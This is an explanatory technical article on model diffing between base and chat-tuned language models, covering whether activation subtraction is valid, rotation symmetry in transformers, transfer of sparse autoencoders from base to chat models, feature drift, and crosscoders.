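# Shared representations in base and chat-tuned language models

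## What subtracting one model's activations from another's assumes

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference optimization then raises the probability of answers that human or automated judges preferred. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

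Post-training typically takes far less computation than pretraining. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) therefore expect it to make limited changes, so comparing the base and chat models might be easier than explaining either from scratch. This comparison is called model diffing. In its simplest form, researchers run both models on the same text, record each model's internal state at the same point, and subtract one from the other. The difference shows what post-training changed only if a given direction in the internal state represents the same thing in both models.

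### Activations and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which carry one vector for each input token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. Each layer computes something from a linear projection of the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. From here on, "activation" means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token.

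Directions in activation space often correspond to something a person would recognise, though single coordinates seldom do. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a property such as "this text is in French" has its own direction, and the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, doubt that every feature takes this form but see significant evidence for a weaker version of the hypothesis.

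Models also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space of 2,000 dimensions holds at most 2,000 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a measurement along one of them also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. This interference does limited harm as long as few features are active on any one input.

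A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding feature directions that nobody has named in advance. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of non-negative strengths, nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training pushes that sum towards the original activation while keeping the list sparse. The learned directions form the SAE's dictionary, and each entry is called a latent.

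Other tools start from a property the researcher has chosen. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that learns to detect the property from activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace probes to a wave of studies that tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be extracted from a layer. A difference in means is simpler. The researcher averages the activations over texts that have the property and subtracts the average over texts that don't. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes often pushes the output towards the property, and a vector used this way is called a steering vector. Chen and colleagues made one for each of several languages by subtracting the mean activation on English tokens from the mean on the other language's tokens, using 100 paired examples per language.

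Subtracting one model's activations from another's assumes that the two models use the same coordinates, which needs to be justified. A difference in means doesn't require this assumption because both averages come from the same model.

### The algebra of the difference

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) defines the activation difference as the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's, at the same layer and token of the same text. It averages the middle-layer difference over 10,000 samples of web text at each of the first five tokens, then interprets the averages by converting them into related tokens and using them as steering vectors. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking, the tokens included "Culinary". A language-model agent given such results did more than twice as well at naming the broad purpose of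 the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also uses activation differences to identify what fine-tuning was for, turning them into verbal descriptions on prompts that never mention that purpose.

Subtraction can work, but these cases are favourable because the fine-tuning covers one subject and leaves a strong constant bias. *Narrow Finetuning* itself warns that such models may not represent chat-tuned models well.

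Let the columns of a matrix D be the directions of the base model's features, and let a_base be the list of their strengths on a given token. Then

h_base = D a_base + e_base

where e_base is whatever the dictionary misses, any constant offset included. If the chat model uses the same directions,

h_chat = D a_chat + e_chat

and subtraction gives

h_chat − h_base = D (a_chat − a_base) + (e_chat − e_base).

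If both models represent each feature along the same direction, subtraction gives the result researchers hope for. A feature that is equally active in both models cancels out, and a feature that post-training strengthened leaves a remainder along its own direction. Some remainders are still not new concepts. Minder and colleagues observed larger activation norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, than in its base version. If the chat model's activations were uniformly 5 percent larger, the difference would contain 5 percent of every active feature. Each feature would still point in the right direction, so an analyst could identify it.

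Now suppose that the chat model represents the same features and that their directions have all turned together. Its dictionary is RD, where R is a rotation, a matrix that preserves lengths and angles. With I for the identity matrix, the difference becomes

h_chat − h_base = D (a_chat − a_base) + (R − I) D a_chat + (e_chat − e_base).

The middle term does not measure any change in what the chat model represents. If a_chat equals a_base, both models represent exactly the same things equally strongly, and the first term vanishes but the middle one remains. Its size depends on the whole activation rather than on the part that post-training altered. Averaging over many texts shrinks random errors but does not generally remove the middle term, because strengths are never negative, so a feature that is often active keeps contributing in the same direction.

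A small rotation of a shared feature can produce a larger difference between activations than a new feature does. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a feature lies along the horizontal axis in the base model and is active at strength 50, so the activation is (50, 0). In the chat model the feature is again active at strength 50, but its direction has rotated by 10 degrees, so the activation is (49.2, 8.7). The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.985, which a reader skimming a table of results would take to mean they are the same. But the difference between the activations is (−0.8, 8.7), which has length 2 × 50 × sin 5° = 8.7. A new feature active at strength 5 in the chat model and absent from the base model would produce a difference of length 5.

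The remainder is also misleading about its origin. It points almost straight up, at 95 degrees to the feature that produced it, so an analyst who looks it up in the base model's dictionary will find whatever feature lies near the vertical axis and conclude that post-training introduced that feature. The spurious remainder shrinks to 5 only when the turn is as small as 5.7 degrees, a cosine of 0.995. Strong features need a much closer match than weak ones, since the same 10-degree turn on a feature of strength 5 leaves only 0.9. If a rotation turns every direction by 10 degrees, the remainder is 17 percent of the activation's length, whatever the features are.

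Few papers state the premise outright. One that does is *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which compares a language model's features before and after training on images. It lists as a limitation its assumption that training produces changes in individual features "rather than wholesale residual-space rotations". Researchers can relax the premise with a crosscoder, which learns a separate direction per model for each latent, or with a fitted map that converts one model's activations into the other's coordinates before the subtraction.

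### Three claims under one word

Researchers who say that two models "share" representations rest this on quite different measurements, and the measurements support different claims.

Subtracting one model's activations from another's assumes that both models represent each concept with the same direction in the same coordinates. For example, the vector for French must have the same entries in the base model as in the chat model. The natural test is to apply a tool trained on the base model, such as a probe or SAE, to the chat model's activations without adjustment.

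A weaker claim is that the features have the same geometry up to a linear map, meaning that a single map converts every feature's direction in one model into its direction in the other. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, but a general linear map can also stretch and shear. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this claim on models of different sizes. They fitted an affine map (a linear map plus an offset) from a layer of the smaller model to a layer of the larger one, and let the larger model finish the computation. GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium reached a prediction loss of 3.08, against 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone and 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone (lower is better). Transferred probes had similar accuracy. Transferred steering vectors worked for some languages and poorly for others, and an SAE moved from the 2-billion- to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 left as much as 42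 percent of the variance unexplained. The models' features therefore correspond only partly. Subtraction is impossible for these pairs anyway, because the two models' activations have different numbers of coordinates.

Summary scores of similarity need the same care. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that the measures it uses are all unchanged by rotation, and that those based on canonical correlation analysis are unchanged by any invertible linear map. Two models can therefore get a perfect score even when a rotation between them makes the subtraction invalid.

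The weakest claim is that the same information can be decoded from both models in some way. If a researcher trains a fresh probe on each model and both probes are accurate, the property is present in both models, but the probes may use unrelated directions. What can be decoded also depends on which decoders are allowed. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features represented in a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with one simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. They place a successful probe near the lower end of their scale of evidence about a feature.

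If two models use identical directions, their geometry matches, because the map between them is the identity. If there is an invertible map between the models, whatever is decodable from one is decodable from the other. But models with matching geometry can use different directions, and the same information can be decodable from both models even if there is no invertible map between them.

### Where a model's coordinates come from

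Two models that start from different random weights have no common coordinates because of the transformer architecture. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that a transformer can be rotated internally without changing its output. Their construction applies any rotation R to the embeddings, so that every token starts at Rh instead of h. It also multiplies every matrix that writes to the residual stream by R, so that the layers' additions rotate too. It then combines every matrix that reads from the stream with the inverse rotation, so that each layer receives the same numbers as before. The stream is normalized before these matrices read it, but the common form of normalization, RMSNorm, rescales each vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. For the older LayerNorm, the proof first absorbs the linear parts of the normalization into neighbouring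 matrices. At the end, the output matrix undoes the rotation. The new model therefore has different activations but gives the same probabilities on every text.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated all of a trained model's matrices, and its test loss, around 3.02, barely changed. Pretraining optimizes only predictions, so the loss does not distinguish between a model and its rotated version. Which one a training run produces depends on the random starting weights and the details of the run.

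In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a very small open language model, each trained from a different random start. From the third layer onward, an SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After one fitted rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions sends nearly every direction to one almost perpendicular to it. The difference between two such models' activations would therefore be about 1.4 times as long as the activations themselves and have no interpretable content.

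One of McCann's numbers fits badly with this account. The dictionaries of SAEs trained separately on the copies matched at an average cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers. Under a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 directions should be closer to 0.2. Perhaps the dictionaries started from the same random values and changed little during training. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs kept close to their random initialization score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The failed reconstruction does not depend on that number, but McCann's paper is a single-author preprint on small models.

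In large transformers, a few coordinates carry values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if training treated all rotations of the activation space alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out normalization and rounding error as causes and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, the usual optimizer, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that small models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent show no preference for the coordinate axes. Training therefore favours the axes to some extent, but the same feature may still end up on different axes in two independent runs.

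Post-training of a chat model, by contrast, starts from an exact copy of the base model's weights, so the activation difference is initially zero on every text and R is the identity. Any departure has to come from later updates, and *Narrow Finetuning* cites earlier studies in which fine-tuned models stayed remarkably close to their pretrained versions in parameter space. Rotating the whole stream would also require coordinated changes to the embeddings and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically that a rotation without these compensating changes alters what the network computes. The gradient has no component in the direction of a coordinated rotation, because the loss is constant along it.

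This argument from common starting weights is good, but it only covers where training starts. Because the loss has zero slope along a compensated rotation, the gradient doesn't drive the coordinates away, but it also doesn't pull them back once Adam's rescaling or the noise of small training batches has moved them. A single feature can also change direction without the whole stream rotating. If the new direction lowers the post-training loss and later layers adjust to it, training will keep the change. Some developers add a penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model, but it normally applies to the output probabilities, which a compensated rotation leaves unchanged. Ordinary post-training has no term that keeps representations compatible with an old model's, so the objective has to include one where compatibility is the goal. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation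 Learning* (2025) does this by minimizing the squared distance between the old model's representations and the transformed representations of the updated one.

Coordinates can shift substantially within a single training run. McCann also compared two checkpoints of one Pythia-70m run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE that explained 91 percent of the variance on its own checkpoint did worse than a constant guess on the other, and applying a fitted rotation raised the variance explained to only 73 percent. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated image was about 0.72, which corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. In a toy model, an SAE transferred between steps 30,000 and 58,000 without adjustment still explained 90 to 95 percent. Post-training comes late and is usually short, so it is closer to the toy case, but it also changes the training objective, which neither of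 McCann's runs did.

Measurements on pairs of base and chat models are mixed. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds coordinated rotations in the weight matrices. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that the two models' directions largely agree on text the chat model did not write, but do not agree on text it generated.

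## Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model and applied to its chat model

An SAE trained on the base model should also reconstruct the chat model's activations if post-training leaves feature directions in place. It should fail if post-training moves them far enough, as McCann's did between independently trained copies of Pythia. The test also has practical value because training an SAE takes hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and researchers can reuse one that transfers instead of training a new one for every fine-tuned version of a model.

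### How the test works

Researchers train an SAE on the base model's activations at one layer, collected over a large body of text. They then run the chat model on some text, pass its activations from the same layer through the base model's SAE, and measure how far the reconstructions differ from the originals. To find out whether the missing information matters, they replace the chat model's activations with the reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. No SAE reconstructs perfectly, so they also train a second SAE on the chat model, test it in the same way, and focus on the gap between the two SAEs' results.

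Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define the usual measurements. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Almost any SAE reconstructs better if it may use more latents, so a comparison is fair only at similar L0. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is

FVU = mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a bad enough SAE scores above 1. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. Papers don't always compute it the same way. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, divide by the mean of ‖h‖² instead, which gives a higher score whenever the activations share a large constant offset.

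The other measurement is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers compare the loss with and without the SAE spliced in. An increase of 0.10 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 10 percent less probability. Some studies convert the increase into a percentage of "loss recovered", where 0 percent is the loss with the whole activation set to zero. Zeroing the activation raises the loss so much that nearly any SAE scores well on this scale. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the loss is 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the activation zeroed, so an SAE that raised it to 2.57 would still recover 90 percent.

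### The first results

The first study of this kind, from 2024, used the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and of Qwen1.5 0.5B, a much smaller model. For each pair, the researchers trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both at a middle layer, using text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. The Mistral SAEs had about 131,000 latents each. The results below are for layer 16 of Mistral-7B on text from the Pile.

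| SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 60.9% |

When applied to the Mistral chat model, the base model's SAE gives a loss of 1.80, almost as good as the 1.78 from the chat model's own SAE. However, it explains clearly less of the variance (60.9 percent against 69.2 percent), even though it uses a quarter more latents. It still does far better than McCann's transferred SAEs did, so the two Mistral models' coordinates are related.

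Transfer in the other direction is weaker. The chat SAE raises the base model's loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE, and explains 15.5 points less of the variance. A rotation between the models can't be the only cause, because undoing a rotation turns every vector by the same angle as applying it, so transfer should be about equally poor in both directions. The base SAE also uses more latents on chat activations than on base ones (L0 of 126 against 95), and the chat SAE uses fewer on base activations than on chat ones (72 against 101). Larger activations in the chat model would produce this pattern, since they push more latents over their thresholds. On Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues shrank the chat activations to the base model's average size before encoding them. This lowered L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy very slightly worse, so a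 difference in size does not explain the gap there.

The asymmetry doesn't hold for every pair of models either. On Qwen1.5 0.5B, the chat SAE explained 69.9 percent of the base model's variance, only 4.5 points less than the base SAE. The base SAE transferred less well, explaining 59.2 percent of the chat model's variance, compared with 76.1 percent for the chat SAE. In a third pair, the first-generation Gemma 2B models, SAEs did not transfer in either direction.

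### Tokens with outlier norms

These numbers all leave out a small group of tokens whose activation vectors are many times longer than usual. Most are the special marker that opens every text, except in the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, where 71 percent are other tokens within the first ten positions. In Mistral-7B, most of the rest are newlines. The group makes up at most about 0.2 percent of tokens, but an SAE trained on one model could not reconstruct them in the other, and the errors spread to later tokens, which draw on the first ones through attention. With these tokens included, the base SAE's explained variance falls from 60.9 to 32.2 percent on the Mistral chat model and to −160 percent on the Qwen chat model. The chat models' own SAEs score almost the same with or without them.

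The chat SAE can reconstruct the outliers that the base SAE fails on, so these few tokens are not just hard to reconstruct. The base and chat models must represent them differently, in length, direction or both. Leaving them out is reasonable when the aim is to describe ordinary tokens. But researchers who subtract activations at the start of a text, as *Narrow Finetuning* does with its first five tokens, should check the activations' norms first, because the outliers concentrate there.

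According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the large public SAE collections Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope also exclude start, end and padding tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, instead filters out activations with very large norms, which in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B mostly belong to the first token. Transfer results from these collections therefore don't cover these outlier activations.

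The 2024 study also found that a small amount of extra training could repair the base SAE. After the original 800 million tokens of base activations, the researchers trained it on 5 million tokens of chat activations, including outliers. On the Mistral chat model, the repaired SAE gave a loss of 1.81 and explained 65.4 percent of the variance, compared with 1.78 and 69.4 percent for the chat SAE trained from scratch. It was also sparser, with an L0 of 86 compared with 101. On Qwen1.5 0.5B, training on 2.5 million activations raised the explained variance from −160 to 74.2 percent. Coming close to the chat SAE's performance with less than 1 percent of the data suggests that most of the dictionary was usable from the start. It does not show that the directions stayed the same, because the extra training could change them and the study does not report how much they changed.

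### Why the loss transfers better than the variance

On Mistral-7B, the base SAE nearly matches the chat SAE on loss but explains much less of the variance. Lieberum and colleagues found the same pattern on Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs on the chat model at three layers, using web documents wrapped in Gemma's chat formatting, and compared them with the base model's SAEs on 1,024 responses written by the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but the gap in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was larger.

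Lieberum and colleagues suggest that post-training mostly "re-weights" features of the base model and also adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An SAE that misses the new features would then have a worse FVU but almost the same loss. They offer this as speculation and don't test it. If they are right, the new features could still matter a great deal to behaviour. Whether a model refuses a request may depend on the first few tokens of its answer, and a feature that acts only on those tokens would barely change a loss averaged over hundreds.

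At least part of the good losses may be due to what the base SAE discards. The chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B predicts text from the Pile much worse than the base version does, with a loss of 2.99 against 2.29. Splicing in the chat model's own SAE raised that loss by 0.43, while splicing in the base SAE raised it by only 0.24, even though the base SAE explained 17 percentage points less of the variance. The base SAE probably discards some of what post-training added, which makes the chat model a little more like its base and so better at predicting this text. On text like this, an SAE can therefore achieve a good loss by erasing the changes that a comparison of the two models is meant to find.

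Lieberum and colleagues found that the base SAE also sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages. They attributed this to the fact that post-training does not teach a model to predict those messages. In the 2024 study, the base SAE lowered the Qwen chat model's loss on user prompts from 4.20 to 3.69.

The chat model's own responses are a fairer test, because the chat model predicts them better than the base model does. In the 2024 study, the chat models generated responses to about 50 instructions. The Mistral chat model's loss on its responses is 0.16, which rises to 0.46 with the chat SAE and 0.49 with the base SAE. Qwen's loss rises from 0.62 to 1.20 and 1.31, respectively. The base SAE still does nearly as well as the chat SAE, so erasure can't be the whole explanation for its success. But both SAEs damage the Mistral model's predictions far more here than on the Pile, which makes the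 small gap between them less impressive. A cleaner measurement would compare the chat model's full output probabilities with and without the SAE, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. An SAE that made the chat model more like its base would then score worse. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses this divergence when fine-tuning some of its SAEs, but not to test transfer.

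### Separating the change of text from the change of model

When a base SAE is applied to a chat model in conversation, both the model and the text differ from those it was trained on. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separated these two changes. The researchers trained base SAEs on six models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B), each at three depths, using 2 billion tokens of web text. Each SAE has 65,536 latents and keeps exactly the 100 strongest on every token, so L0 cannot rise to make up for a poor fit.

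Galichin and colleagues first applied each SAE to its own base model on web text, then to the base model on conversations, and finally to the chat model on the same conversations. Moving from web text to conversations raised the FVU by about 5 points, and switching to the chat model added only another 2 to 3. For the Qwen2.5 models, neither step raised the FVU much, which they attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. The transferred SAEs were about 9 points worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, but those chat SAEs had also trained on conversations, so much of this gap probably comes from the difference in training text.

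When a base SAE does badly on a chat model's conversations, as in the earlier comparisons, the SAE's training data is therefore a more likely cause than post-training. However, the size of post-training's effect varies between models. In the Mistral experiment, the text was the same for both models, and the base SAE still did 7.2 points worse on the chat model than on the base model.

An FVU increase of even 2 or 3 points matters when subtracting one model's activations from the other's, because FVU is a squared quantity and small rotations barely change it. Suppose post-training rotated every direction by 10 degrees and changed nothing else, and the base SAE could reconstruct only the part of each activation that still lay along the old directions. Ignoring any constant offset, the SAE would miss an additional sin² 10°, or 3 percent, of the variance. Subtracting the activations, however,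 would leave a spurious difference 17 percent as long as the activation itself. For Mistral's 7.2-point increase, the corresponding angle is about 16 degrees. These increases are not evidence of a rotation, since new features or a change in which features are common could equally well cause them. But good SAE transfer does not rule out a rotation large enough to make the subtraction misleading.

How well a base SAE works on the chat model can also depend on the layer. Galichin and colleagues went no deeper than about three quarters of the way through each model, and the chat SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues stop at a similar depth. Wang and colleagues went deeper in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained SAEs with identical settings on its base and instruction-tuned versions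 at six layers, and spliced both sets into the instruction-tuned version. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs behaved almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised the loss noticeably more than the instruction-tuned SAE did, and the gap was much larger on the model's own responses.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the deepest representations are the most sensitive to instruction tuning. This is plausible because the last layers prepare the output, which post-training aims to change. Another possibility is that errors at the last layer pass almost directly into the predictions, with no later layers to correct them, although this applies to both SAEs and only the base one did badly. Nobody has shown yet that ordinary chat models follow the same pattern. Still, transfer results from the middle of a model are not a reliable basis for subtracting activations near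 its end.

### How developers of SAE collections now handle chat models

Some of the larger projects now assume that SAEs transfer. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the chat versions, McDougall and colleagues fine-tune the base models' SAEs on responses that the chat models wrote to prompts from two public collections. They justify this by stating that the transfer typically requires replacing few latents and preserves both reconstruction quality and the latents' interpretability. They report no transfer measurements of their own and cite the 2024 study, which did not evaluate the interpretability of its fine-tuned latents.

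One benefit of this approach is that each latent of a chat SAE has a counterpart in the base SAE, so the two directions can be compared by their cosine. A low cosine would be good evidence that moving the latent reduced the training loss. A high cosine is harder to interpret, because short fine-tuning tends to leave parameters near where they started. McDougall and colleagues similarly found that when they built multi-layer dictionaries out of single-layer ones, the directions stayed fairly close to their starting values throughout training. They took this as a sign that the starting values were good, but the directions would also have stayed close if training moved them slowly.

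The Qwen-Scope developers trained their SAEs on base models, except for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, where they used the instruction-tuned version. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead describes new SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on the grounds that these are closer to what people use. Public SAEs therefore now exist for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of some Qwen3 models, but the two sets were trained separately on different data, and their latents don't correspond one to one.

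### Similar activations or feature drift

The 2024 study interpreted successful transfer as evidence that the two models' residual streams are often extremely similar. If the chat model's activation on a token is nearly identical to the base model's, an SAE that can reconstruct one will reconstruct the other. Galichin and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. They believe post-training causes feature drift, in which feature directions stay the same but become active in different contexts or at different strengths. The base model's SAE would then still reconstruct the chat model's activations, even on tokens where the two models' activations are very different.

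To test this, they ran both models of each pair on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept only the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Across the six pairs, the median share of tokens kept was 13.0 percent in early layers, 17.1 percent in middle layers and 12.7 percent in late layers. They then computed two ratios on these tokens.

The explained ratio is the squared error of the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation, divided by the squared distance between the chat activation and the base activation. A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base SAE captures part of what is specific to the chat model on these tokens.

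This test is easy to pass, though, because of how Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens. If two vectors have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least 19 percent of the squared length of either one. Any SAE that fails to reconstruct less than 19 percent of the chat activation's squared length will therefore score below 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports FVUs of 0.19 and 0.23 for two fairly small SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and the share of squared length that an SAE fails to reconstruct is never larger than its FVU. An ordinary SAE that fits the chat model reasonably well should therefore pass.

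A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 also means that the SAE's squared error on the chat activation alone is 30 to 70 percent as large as the squared difference between the base and chat activations. The base activation has its own error. If the two errors were independent and similar in size, their combined squared error would be 60 to 140 percent of the squared difference. They probably cancel in part, since an SAE tends to miss the same things in both models. Even so, an analyst who explains the difference by comparing latent strengths may leave a large part of it in the error term.

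The second ratio, the intersection ratio, is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, which means that about 18 to 67 of each model's 100 active latents were also active in the other. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a low ratio could mean that the SAE represents the chat activations badly, but they rule this out because the FVU rose by only 7 to 9 points. They conclude that post-training changed which features are active.

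Unstable latents could produce some of this low overlap. The SAE keeps the 100 strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, and the latents ranked just above and just below the cutoff may have almost equal strengths. A slight change in the activation can change which of them are kept without any change in what the model represents. Wide dictionaries add to the problem through what Lieberum and colleagues describe as feature splitting, where one latent of a small SAE becomes several specialised latents in a larger one. If an activation moves a little from one of these specialised latents towards another, the SAE may record one feature as gone and another as new. Two SAEs trained from different random starts also learn partly different dictionaries, but that cannot explain the low overlap here because a single SAE encodes both models.

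Galichin and colleagues report no baseline that would show how much of the low overlap comes from drift between the base and chat activations, so this remains open. A simple baseline would be to add random noise to the base activation until it is as far from the original as the chat activation is, then count how many latents stay active. Another would be to compute the same ratio only on tokens whose base and chat activations have a cosine similarity above 0.9. Weighting each latent by its strength would also help, because swaps near the cutoff would then have little effect.

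Even with noise controlled for, the intersection ratio can show that something changed on these tokens, but not whether a feature became active in a new context or its direction rotated. Suppose a feature has rotated in the chat model, so that its direction now lies closer to a neighbouring entry in the base dictionary. The base SAE can only represent activations with its own directions, so the old latent's activation will weaken and the neighbour will become active. Feature drift would produce the same pattern.

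The two explanations can both be partly right. The base and chat activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more on 83 to 87 percent of tokens, and these tokens dominate any average of FVU or loss, so similarity may account for most of the transfer. The rest doesn't require the two activations to match. An SAE has learned to reconstruct the base model's activations on all kinds of text, including activations that have little in common with each other. It will also reconstruct a chat activation, as long as that activation is a sparse combination of directions the SAE has already learned.

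### Whether a latent means the same in both models

A good reconstruction shows that the chat model's activations lie close to sums of a few base-model directions, but not that any given direction still represents what it did in the base model. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the combined error of all active latents, so other latents can compensate for one that is wrong. With a hundred active latents drawn from 65,536, there are many ways for this to happen.

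Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. If feature drift during post-training makes the latent active on quite different texts, the label may be wrong for the chat model even though the direction is unchanged. Suppose a latent is active on descriptions of crime in the base model and on any request for help with a crime in the chat model. An analyst could fairly call it the same feature, now used in more places, or a different feature that now has the same direction. Subtraction would give the same vector in both cases, but the base model's label would be right only in the first.

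Two kinds of evidence could settle such cases: the direction's effect on the output and the texts that activate it. If adding the direction to the activations pushes both models' outputs the same way, the chat model's later layers still use it as the base model's do. Galichin and colleagues test effects on the chat model's output for only one behaviour, refusal. For activating texts, McDougall and colleagues score labels within one model by having a language model write an explanation of a latent from examples, then try to pick out the texts on which the latent is active from a mixed list. The same procedure could use the base model's activations to write the explanations and the chat model's activations to test them. The share of latents whose explanations still worked would directly measure how often a label carries over, which none of the transfer experiments described here measured.

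## Dictionaries trained on both models at once

A base model's SAE has no latents for features that are new in the chat model. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it is a single dictionary trained on both models, and each of its latents has a direction in each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and used it to compare Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model.

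### How a crosscoder sorts its latents

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder receives their activations at the same layer and token. Its encoder turns the two activations into a single strength for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(u_j,base · h_base + u_j,chat · h_chat + c_j)

The vectors u and the constant c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then reconstructs each model's activation from the same strengths, but with different directions:

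ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

Training minimizes

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third, an L1 penalty, keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets its weight.

The vectors d can have any length, and their lengths show how much a latent contributes to each model. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base vector should shrink towards zero. Minder and colleagues measure this with the relative norm

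r_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖))

which is 1 if the base vector has zero length, 0 if the chat vector has zero length, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. They call latents with r of at least 0.9 chat-only, those with r of at most 0.1 base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared.

Latents are called "shared" here based only on the lengths of their vectors in the two models. A large number of shared latents means that the same texts activate something of similar size in both models. It is not by itself evidence of a shared basis, because two vectors of equal length can point in different directions.

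Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. For almost all of the shared latents, the two models' directions were closely aligned. Most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, and Lindsey and colleagues present all of these results as preliminary.

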